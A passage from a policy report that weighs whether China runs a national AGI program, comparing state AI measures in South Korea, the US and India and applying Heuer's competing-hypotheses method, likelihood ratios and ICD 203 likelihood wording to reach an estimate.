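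Motif had the strongest model by one measure. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the ministry's 100 points, with 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users. The index itself was worth 25, as 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (in Korean), reports. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's lead over LG was worth:

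(47 − 31) ÷ 100 × 25 = 4 points

The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert section and 5 points apart in the user section, so a team could easily lose a lead of that size. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable in practice. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores, but in October the contest still included only the other three teams. A government interested only in raw capability would probably have kept Motif.

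Each of the three gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. A B200 performs about 2.25 petaflops, so at 40 percent of capacity the training run from earlier sections would take:

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6.7 million seconds, or about 77 days

A team can train a good general-purpose model with that, but not one to match the frontier.

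The contest passes the aim test in a loose sense, because the ministry wanted general-purpose models. It fails the other three. The ministry set the target and the scoring, but it couldn't stop LG from training something else with its own money. The state's chips came from new spending. And the state cut the number of teams it subsidized but not the number of labs, because the companies that lost kept working. In September Naver Cloud won a separate state-backed project to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). Kakao, which also failed to win a lasting place in the contest, is one of three companies sharing 512 state-supplied B200s to run a free public AI service (Nam, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026).

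### South Korea's turn to one large project

In October 2026 the ministry announced a second project on a different scale. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in return for shares. About 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion would buy training data. Companies must add private money. The 2027 budget, which parliament passed on December 2, includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to start work on a top-tier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026, in Korean). *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese), citing Reuters, reports that the ministry plans to choose a lead developer by open tender, perhaps in February, and begin in March.

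In an interview published by 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (in Korean), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said companies and experts agreed that Korea could keep up at the frontier only by concentrating its resources. He also said the competition had entered a new phase with the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, so Korea's decision to concentrate its chips was partly a response to a private American company's model.

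The 2027 plans also include about 1,000 chips for each of the contest's two finalists and about 2,000 for the public AI service. The new project would get 10,000 of about 14,000 state-supplied chips, or 71 percent, and a larger share of the computing power because its chips are newer. This is still a small part of the country's total. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, including 60,000 for Naver.

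The project could come closer to a national AGI program than anything China has announced. Whether it passes the control test depends on what rights come with the state's shares, which the ministry has not settled. The ministry also has not decided whether to set up a single company for the work. The finalists may join or stay out, and Naver would have enough chips to compete, so exclusivity looks unlikely. The aim is modest by the standards of an AGI race. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes to come close to China's best open models. The ministry already has a smaller "AGI project", but the name is weak evidence of a national AGI program.

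The shares have an ordinary explanation. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐* (in Korean), the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that he had first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. Giving a company ten times as many chips as before would have looked like favoritism, so the ministry opened a new call and switched from grants to shares. Bae also denied that the president had ordered the project. An opposition lawmaker, who put the project's total funding at 16 trillion won including private money, still feared it would give a few insiders a monopoly.

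The 2025 contest may fade. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that companies and public bodies will prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. The 2025 contest is still a good example of consolidation without an AGI program. The new project is not such an example, at least until its terms are public, because it may itself be a small national AGI program.

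### The Genesis Mission and the Intel stake

An analyst in Beijing who read only American official documents could make a strong case that Washington had a national program. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. It directed the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform and use it to train scientific models and AI agents. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A month later the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. It had already announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory, as many as the Zhengzhou cluster has.

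The department can decide what its own laboratories train, so the mission partly passes the control test. But the order concerns fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and the government already owned most of the computing. The AI companies that signed agreements are direct competitors and kept their own models and clusters. The Genesis Mission is a large shared scientific facility, and Zhengzhou is probably one too. If Zhengzhou is alarming because a state owns it and a frontier lab could one day use it, the Argonne machine is equally alarming for the same reasons.

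The US government agreed to take a much larger share of Intel than the Chinese state took of DeepSeek, but with few powers over the company. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already awarded but not yet paid. That share is about 35 times the 0.28 percent that China's national AI fund bought in DeepSeek in June 2026. The US government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases. In December 2025 the government also planned to take a stake in xLight, a startup developing light sources for chipmaking, in return for up to $150 million.

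The US government's stakes in Intel and xLight resemble China's support for its chipmakers more than its investments in labs, because both companies supply the chip industry and don't train frontier models. Still, the stakes show that a government can become one of a technology company's largest shareholders without planning to run it. A voting stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would be a closer comparison and harder to dismiss as a sign of a national AGI program.

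### American control over model releases

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on access to the most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, reports that the order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and that it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The legal publication Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have required licenses without the backing of an existing law.

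The description "voluntary" soon became hard to believe. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that on June 12 the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from using them, and the company could not restore them until July 1. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. In July a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

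Several critics see growing state control here. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share models with other governments.

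The James Madison Institute explains how control over releases could lead to broader control over AI labs. If officials decide whether a finished model can reach customers, they can demand concessions unrelated to safety. A lab that expects such demands might also change what it trains next.

The government's known actions are evidence against this reading. It decided who could use finished models, but nothing public suggests that it told Anthropic or OpenAI what to train, moved chips from one to the other or pressed them to merge. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had more to do with its feud with the administration over military use of Claude. A government trying to recruit a leading lab for a national program would be unlikely to punish it.

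This second argument fits the public record better, and the American measures fail the control test for the same reason as China's chatbot rules. But the framework is secret, so outsiders can't rule out terms that affect training. The foreign analyst should also not count the order, the withdrawal and the limits on GPT-5.6 as three separate signs, because all three probably stem largely from concern that the newest models could help hackers.

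### India's shared chips

India's government pools chips that are mostly owned by others. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). Private data-center companies offer chips through public tenders, and the government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the pool had more than 38,000 chips, which startups and universities could rent for under a dollar an hour. The government also runs a platform for sharing datasets and had chosen 12 developers to build Indian models.

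The largest known early award gave the startup Sarvam AI 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. Those chips could complete the example training run in about six weeks, but they make up only about 11 percent of the pool. India has official developers, subsidized computing and shared data, and almost nobody takes them as evidence of a secret AGI program. It also tried to control releases in March 2024, when it told internet platforms to get permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks.

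### Which signs are common and which are rare

In this table, "absent" means there is no known public evidence, so a secret measure could still exist. The entries for China follow the judgments in earlier sections.

| Form of consolidation | South Korea | United States | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned or subsidized computing for many users | Present | Present | Present | Present |
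| State pooling of training data | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Officially chosen developers | Present | Unclear: Genesis partners | Present | Present |
| Officials dividing chips among developers | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| State shares in AI labs | Unclear: planned for 2027 | Unclear: known stakes are in chip companies | Unclear | Present |
| Limits on releasing or exporting models | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
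| Travel approvals for AI staff | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present, by press reports |
| State-ordered mergers of labs | Unclear: one company under discussion | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Most of the country's new chips reserved for one lab | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Private clusters seized or rivals told to stop training | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Public computing and pooled data are common everywhere, and official teams and chip allocation are common outside the United States. A simple formula turns such counts into rough probabilities. If a sign appears in *k* of *n* comparable countries, Laplace's rule of succession puts its probability in the next one at:

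(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For a sign present in all three comparison countries, the rule gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. Even if a national AGI program were certain to produce the sign, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which would raise an observer's estimate from 5 percent to only about 6 percent. For a sign absent from all three, the rule gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent, so the ratio could be as high as 5, which would raise the same estimate to about 21 percent.

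Three countries are therefore enough to show that a sign is weak but not that it is very strong. The illustrative ratio of 30 given earlier for the seizure of private clusters depends on a further judgment that no government would accept the lawsuits, lost investment and angry companies without a very good reason. The three countries also influence each other, as Korea's response to Claude Mythos shows, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would. The table records only whether a measure exists, so a pool of 38,000 chips and one of a million would get the same entry.

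The absence of travel approvals in all three countries is weaker evidence about China than it might seem, because all three are democracies where such a rule would face challenges in court. China's past practice is a better guide. It already restricted travel for people in other sensitive jobs, which makes the approvals much less surprising.

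## Putting the signs together: a worked assessment of China in December 2026

China has state shareholders in its labs, a national computing network, rationed chips, a national data company and travel approvals for AI staff. Each of these signs barely changes the odds that a national AGI program exists. Adding them up can mislead an observer into concluding that one must exist, because the signs may fit other explanations equally well and several may share a single cause.

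### Ruling explanations out

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed a method to make analysts consider more than one explanation. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes how most analysts choose the answer they suspect is right, find that the evidence fits it and stop looking, overlooking that most of that evidence fits other answers too. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

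In Heuer's method, the analyst lists every reasonable explanation and makes a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst checks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation and removes evidence that fits them all equally. The analyst then goes down each column looking for evidence against that explanation. Heuer's rule is that the best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the most evidence for it, because an analyst can find plenty of supporting evidence for almost any explanation.

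For China, the possible explanations are a single AGI program, broad industrial policy, a response to the chip shortage, and market forces. "Fits" means an observer would expect the sign if that explanation were the only one at work, and "poor fit" means the sign would be surprising in that case.

| Sign | AGI program | Industrial policy | Chip shortage | Market forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause in the Five-Year Plan | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
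| State shareholders in leading labs | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Fits |
| DeepSeek's founder keeps control of the votes | Poor fit | Fits | Neutral | Fits |
| Manus order and travel approvals | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Poor fit |
| National computing power network | Fits | Fits | Fits | Neutral |
| National data company | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Poor fit |
| Huawei's priority at SMIC | Fits | Fits | Fits | Poor fit |
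| H200 approvals for several rival labs | Poor fit | Fits | Fits | Poor fit |
| About 600,000 H200s left in Hong Kong | Poor fit | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Staff and products of failed labs scattered | Poor fit | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |
| New companies training large models | Poor fit | Fits | Neutral | Fits |

Six of the eleven signs fit both an AGI program and industrial policy, so they hardly help to distinguish the two. The other five fit an AGI program poorly. Market forces alone explain the signs no better, because a free market would not have stopped Meta from buying Manus or left chips in Hong Kong while server prices tripled on the mainland.

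None of the signs fits the industrial policy explanation poorly, partly because it is so vague. A state promoting an industry might back one company or ten, and import foreign chips or refuse them. To test this explanation fairly, an observer has to decide in advance what would count against it, such as an order for rival labs to stop training.

These explanations can be true together, and a mixture fits best. Beijing promotes its chipmakers and data industry and rations chips because they are scarce, and the labs compete for what is left. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to both industry constraints and government policy. Adding an AGI program doesn't explain any more of the signs, and it makes five of them harder to explain.

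Several well-known descriptions of Chinese policy are too broad to show whether China has a national AGI program, because they also fit industrial policy. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the 2026 US threat assessment describes a coordinated national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation (2025) goes further, describing a "single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power", but that project includes using AI throughout the economy.

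Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American companies are racing to build AGI, while China is racing to "maximize reach" with free models that are good enough for many uses. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who care most about widespread use that they can monitor and steer. Both accounts are evidence that China doesn't meet the aim test, though they describe what China does now and can't rule out a separate, quieter effort.

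### Counting causes instead of signs

Heuer's table doesn't prevent double counting. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether fictional graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. People who used Heuer's method gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who used no method. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, users of the method tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened that tendency.

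The size of this error is easy to calculate. Suppose an observer sees five signs: Huawei gets priority at SMIC, officials ration H200s, they tell developers to use Chinese chips, they link idle data centers, and several labs move into the same large clusters. Suppose also that each sign is twice as likely with an AGI program as without one. The observer starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

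2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

(1 ÷ 19) × 32 = 32 ÷ 19, or a probability of 32 ÷ 51 ≈ 63 percent

If all five stem from one chip shortage, they count as a single sign:

(1 ÷ 19) × 2 = 2 ÷ 19, or a probability of 2 ÷ 21 ≈ 9.5 percent

Even 9.5 percent may be too high. If the observer already knows about the shortage, and the shortage would have produced all five signs with or without a program, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5 percent.

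Most real signs overlap only partly, so the observer should ask how likely the second sign is once the first has appeared, both with a program and without one. If those probabilities are 60 and 50 percent, the second sign has a ratio of only 1.2. If each remaining sign also has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.2⁴, or about 4.1, and the estimate rises to 18 percent.

The prior matters as much as the overlap.

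| Prior | Signs count as one (ratio 2) | Signs overlap partly (ratio 4.1) | Signs are independent (ratio 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 32% | 78% |
| 20% | 33% | 51% | 89% |

### The Chinese record as a calculation

To apply this to China, an observer can group the signs by their likely cause and give each group one ratio. The percentages here are judgments, and another informed person could reasonably choose different ones.

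| Group of signs | Probability with a program | Probability without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing technology: Manus order, travel approvals, draft export rules | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Building an AI industry: state shares, data company, computing network | 48% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Rationing: Huawei's priority, rules favoring Chinese chips | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Lack of concentration: rivals training their own models, H200s left in Hong Kong | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

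1.4 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5

A ratio of 0.5 lowers the estimate from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. With a prior of 1 percent the result is about 0.5 percent, and with a prior of 20 percent it is about 11 percent.

The estimate depends on the lack of concentration. Without that group of signs, the others would raise it to almost 10 percent. Heuer advises analysts to recheck the few pieces of evidence that determine their conclusion. Here that means checking whether the labs' new models come from separate training runs, and whether the stockpile in Hong Kong is as large as two unnamed people told Reuters.

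Evidence against a program can overlap too. In the earlier illustration, the stockpile alone had a ratio of 0.4. If the rivals' models had a ratio of 0.3 and the observer treated the two as independent, the estimate would fall to about 1.3 percent. That would be too low, because a program in its first months might not yet have stopped rival labs or changed import policy. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, the Chinese labs share only ideas at first.

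### A program without a merger

Heuer warns against rejecting an explanation just because nobody has found evidence for it. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that before writing that there is no evidence, an analyst should ask whether any would be visible if the explanation were true.

China could run a program without merging any labs. It could give one lab chips through what looked like an ordinary hosting contract. It could also direct several labs through confidential orders, much as Hastings-Woodhouse describes for the United States. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asked whether Beijing would license or lock down a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu expected such a Chinese model before the end of the year. A license would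 pass the control test if it were needed to train the model, but not if it were needed only to release it.

A state institute could also do the work. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry backed in 2020, openly pursues AGI. CSET reports that the institute's director told senior state bodies the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's nuclear weapons and space programs. The institute studies how a system could learn many tasks from little data, and has chosen not to build very large language models. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes state-funded institutes testing AI that learns by interacting with real surroundings.

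If one of these approaches worked, it might need few chips, and an observer who watched only large clusters would miss it. For now, the Beijing institute looks like one more competitor, as Japan's ICOT was. A military institute would be harder to assess because it would publish less. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek's models have become part of the Chinese military's healthcare modernization, but using a finished model is not evidence of a secret training program.

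A secret program based on large models would need a large data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. That threshold rests on a single study, which missed every site in its sample below 10 megawatts. A cluster just under the limit could still handle the earlier example run. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100s, though they think it would be difficult to conceal.

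Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to particular companies, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Most of those 1.12 million probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a hidden cluster would need only some of them.

Hiding a very large site would be expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on 100,000 H100s underwater, but that this would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or performance. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and a government could disguise the construction as mining. Power need not rule out a hidden site this large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of reactors on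 some aircraft carriers.

But a government has little need for such methods when it can hide who is using the building instead of the building. Huawei's site near Hohhot, for example, has no publicly known user.

The best remaining traces would come from people and suppliers. A program of this size would need hundreds of engineers, and some might leak information or disappear from their usual work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that suppliers of specialized data center parts can also reveal hidden sites through their public statements or private records. These traces may appear late. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the public would not know about a nuclear program that was kept secret well enough, although a change of leadership can lead a state to reveal one. *Additional research for Plan A*, a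 set of notes accompanying the scenario *AI 2040*, reports substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions within the team about covert AI projects.

The absence of mergers is therefore weak evidence against a program. If the state would have publicly merged leading labs by now in 20 percent of worlds with a program and 1 percent of worlds without one, then seeing no merger has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 99, or about 0.81. That lowers a 5 percent estimate of the probability of a program to about 4 percent.

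### From weak to strong evidence

This ranking runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest, judged by how rarely each form would occur without a program.

| Form of consolidation | Strength as evidence | Observation that would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| "National team" titles | Very weak | A title comes with reserved chips and a duty to train a particular model |
| Pooling of public data | Very weak | One lab receives national records that officials refuse to its rivals |
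| State shares in labs | Very weak | A company filing reveals a state veto over training runs |
| National computing network | Weak | Owners must let the state start jobs on their machines |
| State carriers hosting labs | Weak | A carrier breaks contracts at several large clusters to make room for one lab |
| Travel and export controls | Weak | Senior researchers from several rival labs join one project within months |
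| Chip rationing | Weak to moderate | One lab gets most new chips while rivals wait for earlier orders |
| Merger of two frontier labs | Moderate; not seen in China | A ministry announces it first, and other labs stop frontier training |
| Several labs' clusters under one operator | Strong; not seen in China | The labs stop separate training and work on one general model |
| Seizure of private training clusters | Very strong; not seen in China | The state gives the clusters to one lab building a general model |

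Circumstances can change how the signs rank. In early 2027, for example, several labs moving into one cluster would be much weaker evidence of a national program because of the American rule on rented chips.

### Writing the finding

Once an observer has an estimate, the wording can still mislead. The US intelligence community's rules, known as ICD 203, are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued. They give each term for likelihood a range:

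- almost no chance: 1 to 5 percent
- very unlikely: 5 to 20 percent
- unlikely: 20 to 45 percent
- roughly even chance: 45 to 55 percent
- likely: 55 to 80 percent
- very likely: 80 to 95 percent
- almost certain: 95 to 99 percent

By this scale, counting one chip shortage as five independent signs turns "very unlikely" into "likely".

Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, rather than how likely the event is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. Analysts must also explain the basis for their confidence. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence language without explaining it.

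For China, the finding could read:

It is very unlikely that China was running a single national AGI program in early December 2026. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because, although company records and new models from competing labs support it, much of the evidence about chips comes from unnamed sources, and outsiders don't know who uses several of the largest clusters. The judgment also depends on the assumption that the leading labs' new models come from separate training runs. It would change if several labs stopped frontier training at about the same time, or if one lab received most of the country's new chips.

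The 2.6 percent result falls under "almost no chance", but it depends on a 5 percent prior that nobody can verify. A 10 percent prior gives a result of about 5 percent, and a 20 percent prior gives about 11 percent. "Very unlikely" is therefore the more cautious term, and an analyst who uses it should also give the numbers. The finding should include alternative explanations, because ICD 203 requires analysts to assess them. Here the analyst could add that a mixture of industrial policy, competition and chip shortage explains the record best.

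Heuer also recommends deciding in advance which events would change the judgment, because people can explain away almost anything afterward. DeepSeek's prospectus is an early chance to do this. If it reveals a state veto over training, the observer should raise the estimate, even if the state's stake is below 1 percent. If it lists no special state rights, the observer should lower the estimate only slightly, because a confidential order would not appear among the shareholders' rights.
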